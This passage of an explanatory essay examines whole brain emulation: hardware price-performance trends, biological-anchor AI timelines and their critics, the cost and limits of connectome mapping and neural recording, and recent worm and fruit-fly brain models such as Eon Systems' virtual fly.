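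The doubling time is uncertain too. Epoch finds that price-performance grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3). An earlier Epoch study found doubling times of 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used and 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs available at any given time.

| Error in the requirement | Doubling every 1.7 years | Every 2 years | Every 2.95 years |
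|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 times | 17 years | 20 years | 29 years |
| 10,000 times (Carlsmith's range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s) | 23 years | 27 years | 39 years |
| 10 billion times (from Kurzweil's 10^14 to 10^24 for detailed neurons) | 56 years | 66 years | 98 years |

A forecaster who accepts Carlsmith's range can predict to within a few decades when the hardware becomes affordable, and a company can already afford most of that range. Hardware that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess, cost about $11,000 at the end of 2025. For emulation, the same method gives dates that span a lifetime or more, because the necessary level of detail is unknown.

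An error in the doubling time shifts distant dates more than near ones. Ten doublings take 14 years at the fast end of Epoch's interval and 23 at the slow end, a gap of 9 years. For 33 doublings, the gap is 30 years. Kurzweil told the Computer History Museum that the computing a dollar buys was doubling in less than a year and would increase a billionfold in 25 years. If it doubled every 1.7 years, it would increase about 27,000-fold in that time.

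Twelve quarters is also a short period on which to base a forecast. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives a similar result. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, and a 37-fold gain in nine years is again a doubling about every 1.7 years.

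Sandberg and Bostrom fitted two trends to get their dates. Price-performance rose tenfold every 6.4 years in ordinary commercial computers and every 3.7 years in supercomputers. The last column below is instead calculated from the computing power that $1 million bought at the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years.

| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s | Supercomputer trend | Commercial trend | Epoch's rate |
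|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 | before 2020 |
| Spiking neurons and synapses | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 2032 |
| Electrical state of small compartments | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 | 2055 |
| Metabolites | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 | 2072 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 2048 | 2093 | 2077 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052 | 2100 | 2083 |
| Locations of those complexes | 10^30 | 2063 | 2119 | 2100 |
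| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 | 2173 |

Every new date falls between the two original ones, so the original range was sensible for the trend. The original supercomputer dates were too early from the start. The machine cited to support the 2008 date for 10^15 FLOP/s was Roadrunner, which cost far more than $1 million. At Epoch's rate, a project with $1 billion could have each machine about 17 years sooner than a project with $1 million.

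The lower rows are barely forecasts, because they assume that prices will keep falling at the present rate for another 50 to 150 years, through several changes of technology. Yudkowsky recalls raising a related objection with Kurzweil in about 2004. He asked why computing would keep improving at the pace set by human engineers if machines became as capable as people. Kurzweil answered that research by AI would keep the trend going.

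### Brain-sized models on real computers

With enough computing power, researchers have already simulated brain-sized networks without the right data. Izhikevich's 2005 simulation, with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, took 50 days on 27 processors to compute one second of activity. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a much faster run from 2024, in which researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. It ran at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating about five minutes of activity took about ten hours.

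Relative to real time, the Fudan model ran about 35,000 times as fast as Izhikevich's. But its wiring was still largely guesswork. The researchers extrapolated it from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and the scan could not show individual cells. They also gave neurons an average of 600 synapses each, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has. The model therefore could not contain the author's memories, even though it was based on a scan of his brain.

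In 2025 the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. According to SciTechDaily, the model had nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It simulates electrical signals along the branches of each cell. A 2006 simulation that Sandberg and Bostrom describe had more neurons, 22 million, but divided each into only six compartments. The Fugaku model's wiring comes from databases of mouse cell types and of connections between regions, so it represents a typical mouse cortex rather than that of a particular mouse.

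Fugaku has 158,976 nodes and can perform more than 4 × 10^17 operations per second, or about 4 × 10^10 for each neuron in the mouse model. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need about 3 × 10^21 operations per second, close to Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^22 for a model that tracks electrical compartments. The real figure would be higher if the mouse model ran slower than real time, and lower if much of the machine was idle.

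A peak speed of 3 × 10^21 FLOP/s is now achievable. At 16-bit precision, the chips would cost about $40 billion at the average price for the end of 2025. By Epoch's count, buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last three months of that year. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the Fugaku model, thinks that model shows much larger ones are achievable. He is probably right about processing speed.

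Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Arkhipov, nevertheless identify memory capacity and the bandwidth between chips as the main hardware limits on mammal-sized models, because simulating neurons takes little arithmetic but a lot of data. When a simulated neuron fires, the computer has to look up where the signal goes and how strong it is for each of thousands of synapses, and then perform perhaps a single addition. A chip training a language model can use each number it fetches in many multiplications, but in a brain simulation the chip's arithmetic units are idle much of the time while data is fetched.

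Splitting the model across many chips adds another delay. A neuron's targets may be on hundreds of chips, and at each time step the chips have to exchange their latest spikes before continuing. Programmers can reduce this traffic by sending only the time and origin of each spike, or by packing all the spikes for one destination into a single message. Even so, the 2006 run scaled almost perfectly up to 4,096 processors but lost 23% to overhead at 8,192.

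Price-performance curves don't capture these limits. In 1998 Moravec observed that computers had long come with about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and that his estimates for the brain fit the same ratio. AI chips have far less memory for their speed. Nvidia's H100, which cost about $26,000 in 2025, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s but has only 80 gigabytes of memory, less than a ten-thousandth of a byte for each FLOP/s. A tenth of an H100 would match Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, but holding his estimated 100 terabytes in the same kind of memory would take 1,250 H100s, at a cost of more than $30 million. Ordinary memory is cheaper but slower to read.

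The Fudan run fits this explanation. If each GPU could perform at least 10^13 FLOP/s, the cluster's peak speed was at least 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's range. The simulation still ran 120 times slower than real time, with only a fraction of the brain's synapses.

### Anchoring AI forecasts to the brain

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a mind, while Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated the much larger amount needed to train one. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

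Cotra began with a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it tenfold, on the assumption that engineers' designs were less efficient than evolution's. From the ratio of computation to size in existing neural networks, she inferred that such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (adjustable numbers), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then calculated the training computation as

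F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the computation for each second of the model's experience, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with P. H is the horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether the model is doing better or worse. This may be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. Increasing H from one second to one year multiplies the computation by about 30 million, and Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates ran from 10^31 operations for short horizons to 10^38 for long ones.

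These calculations supplied three of her six anchors. Epoch's explanation of the method describes two others. One is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, which is about 10^24 operations at 10^15 FLOP/s. The other is all the computation evolution has performed since the first neurons. The sixth uses the genome, as Kurzweil's argument about the brain's design does, and assumes that the model needs about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. None of the six requires the neocortex to be uniform.

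Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result with less computation. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky objected that no such calculation constrains the date. In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only for the first. The brain shows how much computation evolution's design uses, but engineers will use a different design, and they will need less computing as they learn more.

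His best-known argument compares computation to energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain can do only about 100 steps in sequence in the time it takes to recognize something. It compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence, so it may need far fewer operations in total.

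The analogy is a little too strong, because computation limits what a learning system can do more directly than electricity does, and larger training runs have reliably produced more capable models. In Yudkowsky's essay, which is written as a dialogue, an imaginary Moravec gives a better reply: evolution produced general intelligence blindly with that much computation, so competent engineers should not need vastly more. Yudkowsky answers that computers should then already have matched the vision and agility of spiders. Defenders of Cotra's method also said that the anchors were meant to bound the date, not fix it, in which case a better design would only bring AI sooner.

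In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concludes that a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and that most current estimates lie between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had expected effective computing, which combines the amount of computing with algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her forecasts for spending and chip prices were close, but algorithms became three times as efficient each year, whereas she had expected them to become about 30% more efficient.

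Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, but progress turned out to be faster on hard problems at the frontier than on an old, fairly easy one. She had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

The arithmetic behind the hardware dates also gives the size of the error. Effective computing takes about 22 years to grow a trillionfold if it increases 3.6-fold a year, but under 12 years if it increases 10.7-fold. Alexander reports that the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which moved its date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030. By contrast, removing the strangest anchors barely changes Cotra's result, because the highest and lowest cancel out.

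Yudkowsky was right that knowledge of how to build AI was the weak point of Cotra's forecast, and right to expect AI sooner. But he doubted that anyone could plot that knowledge on a graph, and a measured rate of algorithmic progress would have corrected most of Cotra's error. He also expected a new paradigm. Alexander thinks none has arrived, although some of Yudkowsky's defenders count models that improve their answers by computing for longer as one. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), later forecasters, including Davidson, kept the brain-based requirement and added the speed-up from AI doing AI research.

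Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 now looks better than Cotra's more careful estimate of 2052, even though his hardware forecasts were off by a factor of 100 or more. More efficient algorithms made up the difference, along with much larger budgets, which let the leading developers train their models on entire data centers.

Algorithmic progress helps emulation much less than it helps AI, because an emulator has to reproduce the brain's own dynamics. Better programs can save some computation, but they cannot leave out a process that affects what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom did not include such savings in their dates. The threefold yearly gain that brought AI forecasts forward by decades is therefore no reason to move emulation dates by nearly as much.

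## Mapping and recording a brain

The Fudan team had enough computers to simulate 86 billion neurons but had to guess most of the wiring between them. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better emulations is now a lack of experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. They estimate that neuroscientists' ability to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. By comparison, at Epoch's rate, the computing power a dollar buys grows more than 50-fold per decade.

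Brain emulation requires a map of the wiring and recordings of neural activity. Researchers make the map from dead tissue, which they can cut up and study for as long as they like, but they have to record activity in a living brain. Modelers use the recordings to set parameters that the wiring doesn't determine, such as how strongly each neuron responds, and then to check the model's predictions.

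### From tissue to connectome

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large consortium mapped about a cubic millimeter of one mouse's brain. They first fixed the brain with chemicals to preserve its structure. A machine then cut the tissue into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometers thick. The cutting took 12 days, and people watched in shifts around the clock so they could stop the machine before it ruined several sections in a row.

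Five electron microscopes then photographed the sections for about six months and produced 2 petabytes of images. The images need fine detail because the thinnest branches of neurons are easy to lose. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the largest usable voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, at a few tens of nanometers.

Software aligns the images and follows each neuron from one section to the next. Januszewski and Rieger (2026), in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, describe the software's two main errors. A split error cuts a branch off its neuron, and a merge error joins parts of two neurons, so that one appears to have the other's connections. *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* reports an average of 108 micrometers between errors along the longer axons,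 the fibers that carry a neuron's output, in a reconstruction of mouse hippocampus. At that rate, a one-centimeter axon would contain more than 90 errors.

People correct these errors by hand, a step connectomics researchers call proofreading. It is fairly quick for compact cells. For the mouse retina, *Eyewire II* reports median times from 2 minutes for the simplest cell type to 41 minutes for the widest. Even so, 111 people took a year to check about a quarter of the estimated 100,000 cells.

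The last step is labeling the neurons. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) sorted the 166,691 neurons of a male fruit fly into 11,691 types by shape and connections, and used software to predict which neurotransmitter each neuron releases.

Berg and colleagues' fly map is among the best in existence, but it has large gaps. The software missed about one synapse in five, and nearly one in five of those it reported was wrong. Only 40% of the detected connections have a proofread neuron at both ends. Most of the others lead to a fragment on the receiving side that nobody has attached to a neuron. The team considers this at least comparable to earlier fly maps.

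How much proofreading a map needs depends on what the map is for. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, found that simple measures of a whole network stabilize as proofreading continues, so a team can estimate when more proofreading would change them little. Someone studying the general layout of a circuit could stop there. But those measures can stabilize while many individual connections are still wrong, and Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation requires verified connections.

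### What a connectome lacks

A connectome shows which neurons connect but gives only indirect evidence of how strongly. For the worm C. elegans, researchers have estimated a synapse's strength from the number of sections it spans. The true strength also depends on receptors and ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles into the cell, and electron microscopy reveals very little about either.

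The map also shows the brain at only one moment, so it contains the connections that learning has produced but not the rules by which they will change. An emulation without those rules might keep old memories but be unable to form new ones.

Signals that bypass synapses are missing too. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small signaling molecules that can travel between neurons with no synapse connecting them. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of peptides and receptors, but no map shows where the molecules go from moment to moment. Many maps also leave out some gap junctions, which pass current directly from one neuron to another. Glial cells appear in the images, and the mouse reconstruction includes several kinds, but nobody knows how much of their function an emulation would have to reproduce.

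### The maps so far

Gerry Rubin, a senior author on the male fly map, was a graduate student in Cambridge when researchers there began mapping the worm. He recalls in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that they had bought a giant computer for the job and took about two years to realize it was nowhere near powerful enough. They printed the images and traced the neurons with colored markers instead. The map they published in 1986 combined parts of several worms.

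| Tissue | Neurons | Share of the brain | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | All | Complete, with about ten data sets |
| Female fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Proofread |
| Male fruit fly | 166,691 | All, plus the nerve cord | Proofread |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | All | Imaged, proofreading under way |
| Mouse visual cortex | About 120,000 | 0.2% | A small fraction proofread |
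| Human temporal cortex | About 16,000 | 0.00007% | 104 neurons proofread |

Mapping the female fly brain took 33 person-years of proofreading by volunteers and 287 researchers, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. The male brain took 44 person-years, after 13 months of imaging on seven microscopes. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which announced the male map's formal publication in September 2026, calls it the largest brain map to date.

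The human and mouse cortical samples are each about a cubic millimeter, but the human sample has less than a seventh as many neurons as the mouse one. It contains 150 million synapses, according to Harvard Gazette's *Want to speed brain research?* (2026), compared with 523 million in the mouse sample. Current projects aim for 10 cubic millimeters of mouse brain, about 2% of the whole.

### What a whole brain would cost

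In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated what mapping a complete mouse connectome would require, and Asimov Press reports the main figures. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the project could last 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the manual proofreading at about 100,000 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is nearly three hours for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons.

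Asimov Press now estimates that the same map could be made in about five years for $100 million. The saving depends on expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and Google's PATHFINDER AI system.

Expansion microscopy uses a swelling polymer to enlarge tissue up to 20 times in each direction, so an ordinary light microscope can show details that used to require an electron microscope. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, expects resolution and speed similar to electron microscopy's at a tenth of the cost. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024), he adds that the method can show more than 20 kinds of label in the same tissue, including markers for cell types and ion channels. It could supply some of the molecular detail that electron microscopy misses. One drawback is the size of the expanded specimen, since a mouse brain of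 half a cubic centimeter would fill four liters at full expansion.

Protein barcodes make the tracing easier. E11 Bio genetically alters neurons so that each makes a random selection from 18 marker proteins, which allows 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. If each protein is as likely to be present as absent, two neighboring neurons have a 1 in 262,144 chance of sharing a barcode. Colored antibodies make the barcodes visible, so software can tell touching branches apart and recognize the same neuron on both sides of a gap. Neurons can make these proteins only while they are alive, so although researchers can use this method on laboratory mice, mapping a particular person this way would require genetically altering that person's neurons first.

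PATHFINDER reduces the proofreading by joining segments of neurons and checking whether the resulting shapes are plausible. Asimov Press puts its speed at about 67,200 cubic micrometers of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimeters would take about 3,700 person-years instead of 100,000. Januszewski and Rieger's results imply nearly the same total. Training PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes reduced its errors by 4.4%, which they equate to 157 person-years of work on a mouse brain. At that rate, the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years.

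That is a large improvement, but it doesn't bring the price down to $100 million. Wellcome's figures imply $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, so 3,600 person-years would cost between $250 million and $750 million. The remaining savings have to come from barcodes, cheaper imaging and better software. Payne hoped in 2024 for a hundredfold reduction in total cost within five years, but acknowledged that barcodes needed much more work before they could be used on large volumes. In April 2026 Januszewski and Rieger, who help develop PATHFINDER, still described whole mammalian brains as "far out of reach".

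Other groups are working on the same bottlenecks. Harvard Gazette reports that software sped up electron microscopy sevenfold by directing the microscope to the important parts of each section. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes a University of Illinois method that avoids tracing. The researchers give each neuron an RNA barcode that travels to its synapses, then isolate the synapses and sequence the pairs of barcodes found together. So far they have mapped a little over 1,000 mouse neurons.

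Payne calculates that storing one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, ten times the new estimate for the entire project. A mapping team would therefore have to compress the data as it arrived. A human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes.

Zanichelli and colleagues use $1 billion for a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human brain as the prices at which someone might fund a map. That allows about $14 per neuron for the mouse and about $1.16 for the human. Reconstructing a neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion.

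The cost of mapping a neuron is projected to fall to about $1 by 2030. It took nearly 40 years to fall from $16,500 to $100, halving about every five years. At that pace, another hundredfold drop would take about 35 years, so reaching $1 by 2030 would require the cost to halve every nine months. PATHFINDER shows that a single advance can remove most of one expense, so the old trend may be too pessimistic, but the projection depends on several more such advances in quick succession.

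Extrapolating from the cost per neuron also underestimates the cost of mapping a human brain, because microscopes have to scan the brain's whole volume. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but roughly 3,000 times the volume. If mapping a mouse brain cost $100 million, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion in proportion to neurons and $300 billion in proportion to volume.

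### Recording a living brain

Recording has improved about a hundredfold since 2008, counting both the number of neurons recorded and the recording speed. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing each neuron. The usual method is calcium imaging, in which neurons carry a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the cell is active.

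The best recordings of the worm cover about half its neurons. One team recorded around 150 neurons in the heads of freely moving worms, 1.7 times a second, for 16 minutes per worm. The other neurons are hard to track because they are spread along a body that constantly bends. A worm lives about two weeks, so 16 minutes is less than a thousandth of its life.

Larval zebrafish are transparent, and researchers have recorded about 80% of their brains. In mice, they have recorded about a million neurons, little more than 1% of the brain and all in the cortex. Calcium imaging usually takes 1 to 30 images a second for minutes to hours, typically with the animal's head held still. Some motor neurons in zebrafish embryos fire 40 to 50 times a second, too fast for such recordings to separate the spikes.

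Other methods are faster. Electrodes can time a spike to the millisecond, but they usually record only hundreds or a few thousand neurons near the probe. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond directly to a cell's voltage, has come close to recording tens of thousands of zebrafish neurons at nearly the speed of spikes, but only briefly.

More money would speed up mapping more easily than it would remove these limits on recording. A microscope that covers a larger area records more slowly or in less detail. A mouse brain is about 6,000 times the size of a zebrafish larva's, and it is opaque, so light scatters before it reaches the deeper regions. Enough electrodes to reach every neuron would damage the tissue. Researchers can spend months imaging a slice of dead brain, but they have to record neural activity as it happens. Zanichelli and colleagues expect any emulation of a mouse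 or human to rely on extrapolation from partial recordings.

Even a brain as small as a worm's may take a lot of data to model. One group trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The group estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Researchers can pool these recordings because worms are sufficiently alike. Pooling recordings from thousands of people would reveal what human brains have in common, but not the activity of the particular person being emulated.

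### What uniformity could save

If neurons of one type behave alike throughout the cortex, researchers could measure a sample of each type and assign its properties to all similar neurons in the connectome, instead of recording every neuron. Suppose the human cortex has 800 types of neuron, the top of Marcus's range, and researchers must measure 100 cells of each. A uniform cortex would require measuring 80,000 cells. If each of 100 areas had its own version of every type, the total would be 8 million, which would take a great deal of laboratory work but is only 0.05% of the cortex's 16 billion neurons.

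The truth probably lies between those figures. Lei's group found far more differences between areas in excitatory neurons than in inhibitory ones, so samples of inhibitory neurons may transfer better between areas. In fruit flies, Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of a male's neurons to types in other flies' maps, which suggests that a measurement from one fly could often apply to another. But they defined the types by shape and wiring, and two neurons that look alike may still respond differently.

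Predicting what a circuit does from its wiring is the harder problem. The worm provides the most direct test because researchers know its connections and can identify each of its neurons. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others. They measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that the results often differed from predictions based on the wiring. Much of the difference came from signals released outside synapses.

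This result is evidence against relying on a wiring map alone, but the problem may be smaller in mammals. Worms depend unusually heavily on signals sent outside synapses, and many of their neurons do not fire spikes. Adding the locations of peptides and their receptors to the map might also improve its predictions. A simple model based on the female fly's wiring has reproduced some of the fly's responses to sugar, so wiring alone can be enough for some circuits.

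Before Bae and colleagues cut up the mouse tissue for reconstruction, they recorded about 75,000 of its neurons over 14 sessions while the mouse watched videos. Neurons that responded to similar features were more likely to be connected, both across cortical layers and across several visual areas. If brain regions differ only in scale, we would expect such a rule to hold in more than one area. But all the areas were visual, and someone building an emulation could not use a tendency among thousands of pairs to determine whether two particular neurons connect.

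A more demanding test is under way in zebrafish. Google Research has published a benchmark for predicting the activity of a larval zebrafish brain, and researchers are now mapping the synapses of the same brain. Once they finish, modelers can measure how much knowing the wiring improves their predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues want to learn the relationship between structure and function in small animals first, then apply it to mammals, where complete recordings are out of reach. This plan assumes more uniformity than Mountcastle proposed, because it requires rules that hold across species as well as across the neocortex.

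Uniformity would do little to reduce the cost of the wiring map. It might allow a program that had learned to trace neurons in one area to work in the next, but developers already combine examples from brains that differ far more than two cortical areas do. For example, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, trained a single network on proofreading decisions from mice, humans, zebrafish and flies.

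Mapping a sample of brain tissue cannot replace mapping all of an individual's connections. Even in genetically identical worms of the same age, 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ, although the same neurons mostly touch in the same places. Emulating an individual's brain would therefore require tracing the synapses in every cortical area, even if all the areas share one basic circuit.

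## Working emulations and the dates forecast for a human one

Emulating a brain takes more than a wiring map and a fast computer, or someone would have emulated the worm C. elegans decades ago. Researchers have had its wiring map since 1986, and a modern computer has ample power for its 302 neurons. OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), models of this kind were largely open-loop, meaning the simulated neurons could move a simulated body, but the movement did not change what the neurons sensed. A recent successor, BAAIWorm, closes the loop. Its sensory neurons respond to a 3D environment, and its motor neurons drive the muscles. But it covers only basic locomotion, and it cannot learn because its synapses have fixed strengths.

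The delay came mainly from missing measurements, not from the size of the worm's brain. The map doesn't show how strong the synapses are or where the neuropeptides travel. Many worm neurons also vary their voltage smoothly instead of firing spikes, so a modeler has to know each cell's electrical properties. For a long time, researchers had little besides the worm's movements to fit those properties to, and many different settings can produce the same crawling. But the worm's small size also gives researchers their best chance of measuring an animal completely. The McGovern Institute reports that Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who works on digital brains, considers the worm the most scientifically grounded route to whole brain emulation.

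### A fly brain built from identical neurons

The fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet a useful model of its brain appeared in the same year as the map. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modeled 127,400 neurons as leaky integrate-and-fire units. A unit of this kind adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses what it has added, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. For a neuron with voltage v and synaptic input g, the equations are:

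dv/dt = (g − (v + 52 mV)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

When a neuron fires, g changes in each of its targets 1.8 milliseconds later, by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two cells. The change is positive if software predicts from the microscope images that the neuron releases an excitatory transmitter, and negative if it predicts an inhibitory one. A neuron fires when it reaches −45 millivolts and then returns to its resting level of −52. By these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

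Every neuron in the model has the same constants, so a taste neuron differs from a touch neuron only in its connections. Shiu's group took the constants from earlier work, except for the 0.275 millivolts, the only number they adjusted. Mountcastle assumed less uniformity than this, since he accepted that a cortical column contains many types of cell.

The group tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, the researchers made the sugar-sensing neurons at the tip of the proboscis fire, and the activity passed through neurons in the brain's feeding region to MN9. The activity stayed within a small part of the brain, reaching 45 neurons when the sugar neurons fired 10 times a second and 455 at 200 times a second. MN9 responded every time with the real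 connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 networks after the group shuffled them.

The researchers then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. Four of the other 95 types also had this effect. The model was therefore right about 101 types, or 95%. But only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no effect" for every type would have been right 87% of the time. Across all 164 tested predictions, 91% agreed with the experiments. Excluding these 106, the figure was 84%.

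The model's unexpected predictions are more impressive. One group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, seemed to attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, but too weakly to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, and both predictions held in living flies. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, one set of touch neurons makes 78 synapses onto a key cell. The model predicted that these neurons would still not activate the cell, and recordings confirmed this, possibly because three inhibitory neurons lie between the touch neurons and the cell.

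The failures mostly involve things the model leaves out. The Phantom cell type makes flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model's neurons are silent at rest, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to remove. Another type, Usnea, probably depends on a neuropeptide. Identical units with the right wiring are enough for some short pathways, but not for those that depend on chemical differences between neurons or on activity at rest.

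### Eon's fly in a simulated body

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu heads engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to groom itself and eats. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the fly the first whole-brain emulation in a body to produce multiple behaviors, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Futurism also reported that the model predicted the fly's motor behavior with 95% accuracy. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант notes that this figure is not in the 2024 paper. It matches the 101 correct predictions out of 106, but those predictions were about whether single cell types trigger one movement.

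Eon's engineers were more careful in their own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It allows a fairly clean separation of the measured brain from what the engineers added:

| Part of the demonstration | Origin |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Measured in one female fly |
| Whether each synapse excites or inhibits | Predicted by software |
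| Electrical properties of the neurons | One set of values for all of them |
| Vision | A separate model based on fly wiring and trained on a visual task, with little effect on behavior |
| How strongly taste and virtual dust excite sensory neurons | Set by hand |
| How the brain's output steers the body | Set by hand, for a few of more than 1,000 output neurons |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate walking flies |
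| Learning, hunger and other internal states | Largely missing |

Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain toward the body. Two types of these neurons set the direction, another sets the walking speed, and another starts grooming. Eon's engineers compare this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but a video made this way is not evidence that the fly's wiring can move six legs.

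Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that realistic walking is weak evidence of an accurate brain model. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how the group connected a model of the worm's wiring to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the trained network. Eon set its links between brain and body by hand, but its fly's gait also came from trained controllers. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thinks any random network might make the body walk if it were connected the way Eon's was.

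The environment may also have made the task too easy. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment, and that a body programmed to balance can turn even noisy commands into steps. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, had told the company not to announce that it had uploaded a fly unless it had very good evidence. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the model is not a full copy of a fly. Троицкий вариант reports that by mid-October Eon had still not published a peer-reviewed paper on how it joined the parts.

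### Adding the nerve cord

The map Eon used ends at the neck. Two newer maps, one of a female and one of a male, include the nerve cord, which does roughly what the spinal cord does in people. In principle, a modeler can now follow a signal from the senses to the motor neurons that move the legs.

After the formal publication of the male map in September 2026, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensing to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber fly had trained it so heavily on one song that it made little use of visual input and could not play other songs. Computing power is not the obstacle, since *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a way to run all 166,700 neurons of the male map on one programmable chip.

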